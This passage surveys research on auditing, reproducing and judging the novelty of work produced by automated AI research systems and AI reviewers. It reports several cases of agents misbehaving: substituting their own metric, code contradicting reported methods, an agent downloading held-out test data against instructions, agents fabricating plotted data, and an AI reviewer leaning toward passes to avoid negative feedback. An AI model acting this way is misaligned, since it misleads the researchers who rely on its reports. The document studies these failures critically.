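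Two other AutoResearchClaw papers show why reading a paper is not enough. One was internally consistent but reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a task where scores run from 0 to 1, because the system had substituted its own measure. The other paper's score was within 3% of the re-run, just outside the permitted tolerance, but the code contained neither the compact data encoding nor the fast method for estimating costs that the paper described.

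The ranking of the systems is less reliable than these individual cases. Meng and colleagues designed ScientistOne to meet the standard that their audit measures, so its lead partly confirms that it works as designed. They also had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. The AI Scientist v2 is built to train neural networks, so it needed extensive new instructions. Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule breaches to this mismatch and advise against comparing it with the other systems on compliance with the rules or on methods.

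People confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but nobody searched systematically for failures that the checks missed, of which there are at least two. The ScientistOne program that scrambled table columns counts as clean, and so does a DeepScientist program that used the same trick, although two of the five judges objected to it. Meng and colleagues disclose both cases.

The audit also doesn't check conclusions, and the paper that presents it contains an example of the kind of error this allows. The paper states that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, but in its results table, the human solution to the cloud-routing task costs 626, while those of AutoResearchClaw and AI-Researcher cost more, at 690 and 734.

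### Right number, wrong method

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited work from AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. Their auditor, ReAgent, lists the claims in a report, looks for the code behind each one, and then runs the experiments. It may repair small things such as file paths, but it may not change the method. To establish the right answers, three of the researchers checked the problems that language models had flagged and also inspected the projects that appeared clean.

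Of 96 projects with enough material to audit, 28 had at least one mismatch between report and code. The most common mismatches were an implementation substantially different from the one reported (ten projects) and leakage of test data or labels (seven). One report said that a particular way of adding information to the model's input reduced error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique.

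The results of the two kinds of check can be set against each other:

| | Report matches code | Report does not match code | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported number reproduced | 25 | 8 | 24% |
| Reported number not reproduced | 43 | 20 | 32% |

A project whose number reproduced was only slightly less likely to have a mismatch between its report and its experiment, and with samples this small the difference could be chance. In this collection, re-running the experiment was a poor way to check whether the report described it correctly. Most of the projects with accurate descriptions did not reproduce, many of them for practical reasons. In one project, the file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only part of the process and got 30.66 where the report had 32.24. It recorded the result as blocked instead of false.

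Some auditors performed poorly even with access to the code. The published percentages imply that ReAgent found 23 of the 28 projects with mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, found 19 and wrongly flagged 47. An adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor found all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 projects. It was built to look for other faults, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. ReAgent's accuracy was 78%, not far above the 71% that an auditor would get by approving every project. Its strength is finding most of the mismatches, including seven of the eight in projects whose numbers could be reproduced.

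### Planted claims and human auditors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better-organised trace makes auditing easier. The paper's research system saves a checkpoint of every action, with the code and results at that point, and separate audit agents can search the whole record. The team took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims, and did the same with claims from Kosmos, another research system, and from an ordinary coding agent.

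An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when given DiscoveryAgent's trace. With only the report, it scored 0.268, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims. It scored lower with the other two systems' traces than with DiscoveryAgent's.

The missed errors help explain the gap. In one claim about Kosmos's work, the team had changed the coverage of a type of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the dataset's summary only pointed to another file that held the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the team had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate a model. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was spread over several experiments, and an auditor has no number to look up when a sentence is missing.

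These scores are much higher than those of Luo and colleagues' auditor, but the task was easier. Each altered claim contradicted something in the record, whereas deciding whether an agent chose a fair benchmark takes judgement. The auditing model was also newer. Queen and colleagues note that the test measures how well auditors find errors in traces, not scientific correctness.

They also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. The team inserted false statements into a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, then gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors in it. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

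| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues summarise this as 14 times more valid errors. That ratio depends on a single error caught in the first group, and one more would have halved it. The direction of the result is still convincing, since reviewers with only the code found almost nothing in an hour. The experiment can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the checkpoints, because one group had both and the other had neither. The remaining 19 findings in the second group could be real errors that nobody planted, or false alarms. The agent did raise some false alarms. In one session it reported a statistical error, then withdrew it after the reviewer pointed to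 a figure in the paper.

The most persuasive case was an error that nobody had planted. While examining the protein project, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the held-out test data against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The team went back to the checkpoint at the end of the fifth round, blocked the download and reran the later rounds. Someone reading only the paper could at best have suspected the score, but the trace let the team find the cause and keep the work done before the download.

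### What a trace leaves out

Audits need records that are often missing. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of AutoSOTA's 188 projects, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. AutoSOTA was the only research system they could find that publishes its papers and code together on a large scale. Their 29% mismatch rate therefore applies only to the better-documented half of one system's output, and the rate in the rest could be higher or lower.

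A record can also be incomplete or wrong. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not detect misuse that never appears in the logs. When they planted leakage, they edited the logs to match the code. An agent that can write to its own logs could just as easily make them match a false paper. Logs are therefore better evidence when the surrounding software records them and the agent cannot change them.

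Even a complete and accurate record shows only that the work was done as described. In the learning-rate project, a paper that accurately reported a comparison of the new schedule with a constant rate would pass all four of Meng and colleagues' checks. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a project can be consistent throughout and still have a flawed design. The two reproducible but rejected papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied would probably also have passed such an audit.

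## Reproduction of plans, ideas, results and reviews

An audit can show that a paper agrees with its own records, but not that repeating the work would give the same result. Reproduction tests this, and a researcher or agent can do it in three ways. Re-running executes the original code on the original data, rebuilding means writing new code from the paper's description, and retesting applies the paper's claim to new data or a new model. The names vary between fields. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) use "reproducibility" for tests on the original data. Their agents rebuild social science results from the methods and data without seeing the original code or results.

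| Fault | Re-running the code | Rebuilding from the description | Retesting on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file or broken software dependency | Exposes it | Avoids it | Exposes it only if the test needs the old code |
| Bug in the code | Repeats it | Exposes it, unless the new code has the same bug | Exposes it only if the bug's effect doesn't carry over |
| Choice that the paper leaves out | Repeats it | Exposes it if the second agent chooses differently | May expose it |
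| Test images that also appear in the published training set | Repeats it | Repeats it | Exposes it |
| Result that holds only for one dataset or model | Repeats it | Repeats it | Exposes it |

A successful re-run mostly shows that the released package works. Rebuilding the code from the paper's description reveals more, but the result is harder to interpret because a mismatch can come from the original code, the new code or a gap in the description.

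### Thirty projects, repeated and extended

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) combines these approaches in MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that runs on Claude Code. The evaluator checks work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The team tried it on 30 projects. Agents carried out 20 of them, half on known findings and half on open questions, and human researchers wrote the other ten.

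The evaluator tests coherence, reproducibility and generalisation. It checks coherence by comparing the plan with the code and the conclusions with the results. To check reproducibility, it runs the code, then gives the plan and implementation to a fresh session of the same model, which repeats the experiment without seeing the report so that it can't work backwards from the published answer. Another agent then compares the two sets of results, allowing a 5% difference. The evaluator checks generalisation by trying the finding on a new model or new examples, and any new method on a related task.

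One project studied how a language model completes acronyms. The report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the repeated experiment gave 0.72 in all three evaluation runs. The report did not mention that the original code used only the first 20 examples, and re-running that code would have used the same 20. The human evaluator noticed no problem.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures are inflated because the team ran the evaluator three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. An item with a 10% chance of being wrongly failed in a single run would be wrongly failed 27% of the time, if the mistakes were independent. Some of the failures were also coding errors that the research agent fixed a few steps later.

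Three of the paper's authors worked through the same checklist by hand, with one author checking each project. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It missed, for example, that one neuron's reported effect of 0.13 came from a translation task alone, when it should have been an average over all tasks.

Bai and colleagues also report more than 80% agreement between the evaluator and the humans, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The checklist has about 20 items per project. If each failure is one item, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with the humans about 85% of the time. The comparison with versions that could not run code is more informative. They agreed with the humans only about 45% of the time and failed far too many items. Running the code therefore exposed faults and also cleared work that had looked faulty without it.

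The generalisation test is lenient because the evaluator gets up to three tries to find a suitable new model or dataset and needs only one working example to pass. If a false finding had a 30% chance of appearing to hold on each try, it would pass 66% of the time. The human experts also thought some of these tests were too shallow, such as one that checked only whether a network's early layers played a similar role in another model.

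### Reproduction before there is a result

A research pipeline makes most of its decisions before it has a result, but an agent can still test whether those decisions are reproducible by repeating them. A ranking of ideas is reproducible if repeated or reworded reviews give the same order. A plan is reproducible if two agents, working from it independently, build the same experiment. A review is reproducible if a second run reaches the same verdict.

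Suppose the pipeline behind the learning-rate project starts with four ideas, and a model ranks the new schedule first, followed by ideas A, B and C. With a reworded prompt, the order is A, B, the schedule, C. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs of ideas, while random rankings would agree on three on average. They differ on whether the schedule ranks above A and whether it ranks above B. The choice to start with the schedule therefore depends on the wording of the prompt, and the pipeline can look for better reasons for that choice before anyone writes a plan.

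If the project goes ahead, two agents receive a plan that tells them to lower the rate "at each step". One lowers it after every batch of images and the other after every full pass through the data. Each agent prints the first thousand rates its program would use, and the lists differ from the second entry on. Someone can then correct the plan before paying for twenty training runs. Later, if fresh runs average 76.1%, the 77% figure does not go into the draft. If two reviews of the finished draft disagree, the paper goes to a person before anything else builds on it.

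A paper could still be wrong even if the agents agreed at every point. Both rankings might favour a trivial idea, and both agents might copy the same faulty data script. Suppose an ambiguous phrase in 10% of plans leads both agents to the same wrong experiment, and in the rest each agent independently has a 10% chance of making a mistake. A single build would then be wrong 19% of the time. Two builds that match would be wrong 12% of the time, because comparing them catches the separate mistakes but not the shared ones.

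MechEvalAgent's three runs directly measure how consistent a model reviewer is. For most checklist items, all three runs gave the same verdict on more than 90% of the projects. Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining inconsistency partly to ambiguous items and partly to Claude Code's tendency to avoid negative feedback, which led it to use the ambiguity to justify a pass. Taking the majority verdict raised agreement with the humans to 89.4%. These were narrow yes-or-no items, though, and an overall judgement of a paper's worth has more room to vary between runs.

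Different reviewers disagree more visibly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received conflicting verdicts from outside services, which should have prompted further checks. The agents had enough money for these. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each used less than half of its $3,000.

When AI reviewers agree, it may be partly because they write alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and found that fully AI-written reviews resembled one another slightly more than reviews with human input did (0.486 against 0.467 on a similarity score). However, reviews with similar wording can still reach different verdicts.

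A reviewer can give consistent rankings that are wrong, so its rankings also need to be compared with an outside measure. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI review systems pairs of conference papers and checked whether they preferred the one that did better on measures such as citations and acceptance. The best system was right for 83.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This tested accuracy on finished papers, and none of these studies measured whether a ranking of ideas stays the same when repeated. Such a test would be easy to run, since it only requires shuffling the ideas, rewording the prompt and counting the pairs whose order changes.

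### How well agents reproduce published work

Agents are now good at re-running code in a prepared test. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its published code. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues use it as their example of a benchmark on which accuracy no longer distinguishes the best agents. They argue for using it to measure other things, such as reliability and whether agents take shortcuts.

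Rebuilding a paper's code from scratch is much harder. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to write the code themselves and reproduce the published numbers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall in March 2026. It scored 92% for delivering the required files and 78% for understanding the method, but only 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent scored above 90% on all four measures for any paper.

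Many of the errors did not stop the program from running. In a simulation of atoms in a strong laser field, the agent described the equations correctly but reversed a condition in the code, which excluded the most important ways for electrons to escape. In a nuclear physics task, an agent solved a simpler equation than the paper's. The total binding energies were reasonably accurate, so a check of those alone might have passed the work, but the single-particle energies were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, and the benchmark allowed an error of 0.5 MeV.

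Some agents invented data. One wrote most of a quantum simulation, then plotted exponential curves with fixed constants in its figures instead of the simulation's output. The instructions had forbidden this. Qiu and colleagues observe that agents seemed to drift from such instructions during long tasks.

Agents also made errors when they filled gaps in the papers with whatever was most common in their training data. One older paper used the letter k for the string tension, a measure of the force between quarks. The agent mistook it for κ, a different quantity used in modern software, and mixed the two conventions. A second agent with similar training might well make the same mistake, and the two rebuilds would then agree on a wrong result.

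Newer models have appeared since March, and these scores may not apply to them. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. PRBench's time limits, which ranged from a few minutes to six hours, may also have lowered the agents' scores.

In July 2026, two projects used agents to examine current papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. SAI Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation, fewer than 1% of submissions. Its agents extracted each paper's claims, downloaded the code and data, ran the experiments where possible and compared the results. Tan is also an author of the MechEvalAgent paper and of Nguyen and colleagues' study, so these findings do not come from fully separate groups.

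Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims. It says the agents reproduced more than two claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) also gives counts of 34 and eight, but out of 105 completed reproductions, and sets the lower threshold at more than 40% of claims, which is the same as more than two claims when a paper has exactly five. In both reports, the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one in ten of these highly selected papers.

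The other project was an open challenge that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran from 15 July to 2 August. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and accepted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23% of papers, at least one claim was false or contested.

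Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. Huxiu reports SAI's estimate that fully re-running an oral paper would cost about $8,900 at the median, and more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers. Oral papers may be unusually expensive to re-run, but many participants could probably afford only a small version of the experiment.

Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, shows how little a small-scale reproduction can establish. The original paper claimed that a system for recommending AI agents also worked on a marketplace it had not seen. The logbook tested this with five mathematics problems as a stand-in, reported 80% accuracy and called the result "directionally consistent" with the claim. Four correct answers to maths problems are almost no evidence about how well the system recommends agents. The logbook did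 label the verdict "toy-scale", and such results should be left out of any count of confirmations.

### A false paper or a failed attempt

A failed reproduction is weak evidence against a paper if the agent often fails on sound papers too. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and an agent reproduces half of the true claims and one of the 20 false ones. It fails on 59 claims, 40 of which are true. Of the 41 claims it reproduces, 40 are true. A success by this agent is therefore strong support for a claim, while a failure is mainly useful for deciding what to check next.

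Physicists reproduced every paper in PRBench before the agents tried, so an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is not evidence against it. In studies such as SAI's, nobody knows beforehand which claims are true. Running the same agents on papers known to be sound would give these studies a similar baseline.

It also helps to separate claims that an agent tested from claims it did not. The median reproduction score in SAI's study was 28% to 30%. When SAI left out experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, so much of the apparent failure came from claims that the agents had not fully tested. Four papers relied on AI models that were no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, whether or not the claims are true.

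*ClaroAI-Bench*, a set of 35 biomedical papers, grades an agent separately on whether it can find the data, get access to them, obtain the code, rebuild the software environment and reproduce the results. An agent stopped by restricted patient records has found an obstacle to checking the paper, not an error in it. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) similarly tracks individual claims separately. Its workflow makes each selected claim a target and has the agent record the evidence for it, so that progress on one claim can't hide a gap in another.

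Independent attempts can show whether a failure is the agent's fault. In the Hugging Face challenge, separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. If they tested the same claim at the same scale, either at least one attempt went wrong or the paper was too vague about which experiment to run. Repeated failures are more informative, but less so if every team used a similar model that filled in a missing detail in the same wrong way.

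The best evidence against a paper is a specific cause for a failed reproduction, which is stronger than a report that the agent merely got a different number. A main selling point of one of the ICML papers was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In fact, 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained, about eight times as many, which directly contradicts the paper. Another paper had a table of scores from a judge model, but its public code contained neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores. This leaves the table without support, though the authors could still have the missing files.

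### What research systems release

Reproducing work from automated research systems depends on what their builders publish. Ding and colleagues coded the public record of 24 systems and found a large gap between code and the other materials:

| What the builders released or disclosed | Systems out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 | 67% |
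| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

A team that has only the code can try to re-run a system but may be unable to tell whether a different result comes from an error or from random variation. Five of the 24 systems come from neighbouring fields such as chemistry and materials science, and leaving them out raises the share with seeds or traces only to 42%. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs. SAI found missing files and broken dependencies in leading conference papers, so 83% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these systems that another team could re-run from public code.

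The coding also needs reproducing because it relies on one person's reading. A second coder independently classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of judgements about released materials, but only 60% about novelty checks, 60% about result selection and 50% about the system's autonomy. The figure for novelty checks is therefore much less reliable than the figure for code.

However, the first coder had read the full papers and the second only the abstracts. An abstract seldom explains how a system checks novelty or picks its results, so the second coder may have disagreed only because they lacked this information. Similarly, an agent may fail to reproduce a paper only because a file is missing. Giving a second coder the full text of the same ten papers would show how much of the disagreement remains.

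## Studies of whether AI work contributes anything new

A finding's value depends on what others have already published, what the field cares about, and what later researchers do with the result. In the learning-rate project, a real gain from 76% to 77% could be an old finding under a new name or the first sign of a better way to train networks, and the code and logs would look the same either way. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that ran three studies of human cognition. It notes that no objective test of a manuscript's quality exists, so its team asked experts to review the agents' papers.

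### How novelty checks work and fail

Most pipelines that generate ideas compare them with the literature before using computing time on them. In the AI Scientist, described by Lu, Lu and colleagues in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), a model first scores its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then runs up to ten rounds of searches in Semantic Scholar, adjusting its queries as results come in, and discards the idea if it closely resembles a published paper.

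A check like this can miss the earlier paper, as happened with micro-batching. It can also find the paper but fail to recognise the same idea in different words, or reject a new idea because it shares a topic with old ones. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the last two faults. The researchers took 95 machine-learning papers too recent to be in the judging model's training data and had a model rewrite each one as four research proposals. The closest rewrite changed only the voice, and the most distant started from a different theory. Each check received a proposal and a list of up to 20 papers, first with the original included and then with it removed, which made the same proposal new relative to the list. The researchers also tested the checks on 400 model-written ideas, each containing at least one contribution that researchers later published.

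Liu and colleagues tested checks from seven published systems, including the filter from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. The last row of the table shows Liu's team's own check, ClaimNov.

| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected | Same proposals rejected with the original off the list | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
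| AI Scientist v2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

Of the seven existing checks, only CoI-Agent's distinguished old ideas from new ones well. The filter from the 2024 study rejected almost everything, whether or not the original was on the list, so a rejection from it carries very little information. Most reworded copies got past AutoResearchClaw's check because it compares words. The first version of The AI Scientist rejected all 380 copies, but for 88 of them the papers it cited as grounds did not include the original. The results for ResearchAgent and ScholarEval are less certain because Liu and colleagues had to choose the pass mark for both.

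A pipeline can tolerate some false rejections because it can easily generate another idea. But a check that rejects whatever resembles earlier work will steer the pipeline away from follow-up studies, which make up most of science.

ClaimNov tries to avoid this by splitting a proposal into one to four claims, each about a problem, method, resource or result. For each claim it retrieves similar claims from earlier papers. A language model rates how fully each of them covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete), and the software rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. With e₁ as the highest rating, e₂ as the next and so on, the claim's coverage is:

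(e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

Suppose the search finds three earlier claims about learning-rate schedules, rated 5, 3 and 2. These ratings become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives a coverage of 0.75 and a novelty of 0.25. But the first paper completely covers the new claim, which therefore has no novelty. Because averaging understates a single decisive match, a stronger model reads the matched claims and gives the verdict. The system caught 367 copies with this model and 349 with the scores alone.

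Rejecting a proposal whenever an earlier paper covers one of its central claims also works badly. That rule caught every copy but rejected 57% of the ideas that researchers later published, because new work usually includes some existing ideas.

ClaimNov's 97% comes from an easy version of the problem. The proposals were disguised but complete copies of earlier papers, and the original was always on a short list, whereas a real check has to find it among millions of papers. Liu and colleagues also tested ideas that one model had generated freely and a second had matched to one earlier paper. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of these, compared with 55% for a judge that read the nearest abstracts. The matched ideas are less certain to be repeats than the disguised copies are, but they are closer to what a research pipeline produces, and ClaimNov may be letting many repeats of this kind through.

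ClaimNov was also poor at identifying where a borrowed contribution came from. When the researchers worked a known contribution into each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov correctly passed 91 of the ideas but named the borrowed paper for only 25. An ordinary keyword search ranked that paper first for 74, and it could be combined with ClaimNov at little cost.

Even an accurate novelty check does not measure worth. In another test, Liu and colleagues used 160 proposals based on conference submissions in which a reviewer had disputed the novelty of one contribution. Only one of the seven existing checks had a much higher rejection rate for proposals based on papers the conference had rejected than for those based on papers it had accepted. The AI Scientist's first version rejected 40% of the proposals based on rejected papers and 53% of those based on accepted papers.

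All these checks also assess one idea at a time. A pipeline could accept fifty proposals for learning-rate schedules, each different from every published paper, and still have explored only one small question. The model in the 2024 study soon began repeating itself even when instructed not to, according to New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts*. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. To detect this narrowness, a check would have to compare the proposals with one another as well as with the literature.

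The range of topics may also depend heavily on the prompt. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes 13 development runs of a system that picks its own research questions. Changing the one or two sentences that set the research area greatly shifted the topics of the candidate questions.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared research ideas from people and from a language model. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas on seven topics. Each received $300, and the five best human ideas earned a further $1,000. A language-model agent wrote ideas on the same topics, and a model then rewrote all the entries in a uniform style to hide their origin. Seventy-nine experts read the ideas blind and wrote 298 reviews.

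The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They also found the model's ideas more exciting. New Atlas reports that the model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher on expected effectiveness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea written by either an expert or the model, spent more than 100 hours on it and described the results in a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model's advantage disappeared and the finished projects based on human ideas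 did better.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that better researchers chose the human ideas. Novelty scores fell even though the underlying idea stayed much the same. One likely reason is that readers of a proposal assume the best about missing details, while readers of a finished paper see the idea as carried out with specific datasets and baselines.

A gate that ranked proposals by human experts' ratings of novelty would have favoured the model's ideas and gained nothing, so replacing a model judge with a person at this stage is not enough. However, the comparison is between the averages of two groups. It does not show whether proposals with higher ratings led to better papers within either group, which is what the designer of a gate most needs to know.

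The two studies support splitting the contribution check into two steps. A literature search can still come first, but judging whether the remaining ideas are worth pursuing can wait until after a small pilot experiment. For the learning-rate project, one short run compared with a good existing schedule would be more informative than a panel's opinion of the proposal.

A pilot can also mislead if an agent runs it carelessly. In the project by Kirgis and colleagues, the experts rejected both of the agents' papers but had found some of the agents' early directions impressive. The agents dropped these directions after trying them on low-quality or synthetic data, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

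The 2024 study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. No team appears to have repeated the two-part experiment with newer models, so the size of the gap in 2026 is unknown. Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 well-cited papers. Another model judged that 407 of these contained at least one contribution that later papers established and none that earlier papers had covered. A newer model can evidently anticipate where research will go. But an idea that other people publish within months may be the obvious next step, and nobody compared these ideas with experts' ideas from the same abstracts.

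*Scientist World* (2026) runs experiments instead of judging ideas on paper. It scores an AI research system by how far the system's method improves on the human researchers' method. This shows whether an idea works, but only where success can be defined by a number. Lange and colleagues found that, on four of five tasks, their system's projects with better task scores also tended to get better AI reviews. But they warn that a higher score often does not imply a better scientific contribution, and that none of their measures captures an idea's novelty.

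### An automated reviewer and a workshop

The AI Scientist reviews a finished paper by having a model write five separate reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, with scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. The model then acts as the conference official who weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper.

Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with the real ones for papers submitted to ICLR. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers. Guessing scores about 50%. They tested papers from 2025 separately because the model could not have learned those decisions in training. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment that measured how well human reviewers agreed.

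| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepted | Share of accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer matched the human figure of 66% but made the opposite mistakes. It accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, while people rejected about half of the papers that other people had accepted. It would do badly as the final check in a pipeline that produces mostly weak papers. If one paper in ten deserved acceptance, only about 15% of the papers it accepted would deserve it.

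Lu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer can reproduce the collective judgement of human reviewers "with high fidelity", which overstates a result of 66%. Even much closer agreement would not show that the reviewer can recognise a contribution, because conferences also accept papers for clear writing, thorough experiments and a fashionable topic, and a model could predict many decisions from these alone. In papers by people, such qualities probably tend to accompany good ideas, but an agent can produce them without a good idea. The reviewer gives a separate score for contribution, but the comparison with ICLR uses only the final decision. A more direct test would replace the main idea in good papers with one already published, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the contribution score falls.

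Lu and colleagues found that the AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it ran on newer models, and took this as a sign that its research will keep improving. The scores would also rise if newer models had only become better at writing papers that look convincing.

With the organisers' agreement, the team then submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and the limits of deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the system's papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring one, but the team withdrew it, as it had decided in advance.

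The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, at most one of three typical submissions would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the result can't show whether the AI papers were worse than typical submissions. The team's own researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

People also chose what to submit. They kept the most promising outputs at each stage and picked the final three papers for their fit with the workshop's theme, correct code and proper formatting. They did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, without this filtering, but someone would then have had to find them. The test therefore measured a pipeline in which people selected outputs at every stage.

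Fujimura avoided this kind of selection by reporting all five of his final runs, in which people gave no research input. Outside AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level, but they read only the papers, so this result depends on the same doubtful kind of judge.

Specialists disagree about how original the AI Scientist is. Jeff Clune thought that some of its ideas were truly creative but that it struggled to carry them out, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing who did not take part, told the magazine that the approach lacked "any real novelty", referring to the system's design rather than its papers.

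### AI reviewers at Agents4Science

At Agents4Science 2025, the conference that published Trehan and Chopra's jailbreak paper, three AI reviewers scored each submission from 1 to 6 in the first round. The conference's *Paper Submissions* describes this as a single score for overall quality, novelty and contribution. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 80 of the 315 submissions passed the AI review, and human reviewers then helped choose the final 48.

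The second round removed 32 papers, 40% of those the AI reviewers had favoured. Some may have been rejected for lack of space rather than quality. The human reviewers saw only papers that had passed the first cut, so we can't estimate from the selection how many good papers the AI reviewers had rejected. A conference could estimate this by giving human reviewers a random sample of those rejected papers without telling them the scores.

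A combined score also hides whether AI and human reviewers agree about a paper's novelty. Two AI reviewers gave the jailbreak paper the same score as the human expert, but the matching scores don't show whether the AI reviewers noticed that its method was borrowed.

### Nearly a thousand agents

Over twelve weeks from August to November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. People chose the broad themes and set the budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote 936 studies, typically one each, while criticising one another's work in chat rooms. The organisers' report, *A Society of AI Scientists*, has not been peer reviewed, as Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* notes.

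Two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and a matched set of recent human preprints without knowing which were which. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the averages:

| Quality, out of 10 | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Calibration (how well claims match the evidence) | 9.32 | 7.23 |
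| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The organisers also counted papers that introduced a new method, concept or problem setting. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers did so, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. It does not say whether people or models classified the papers.

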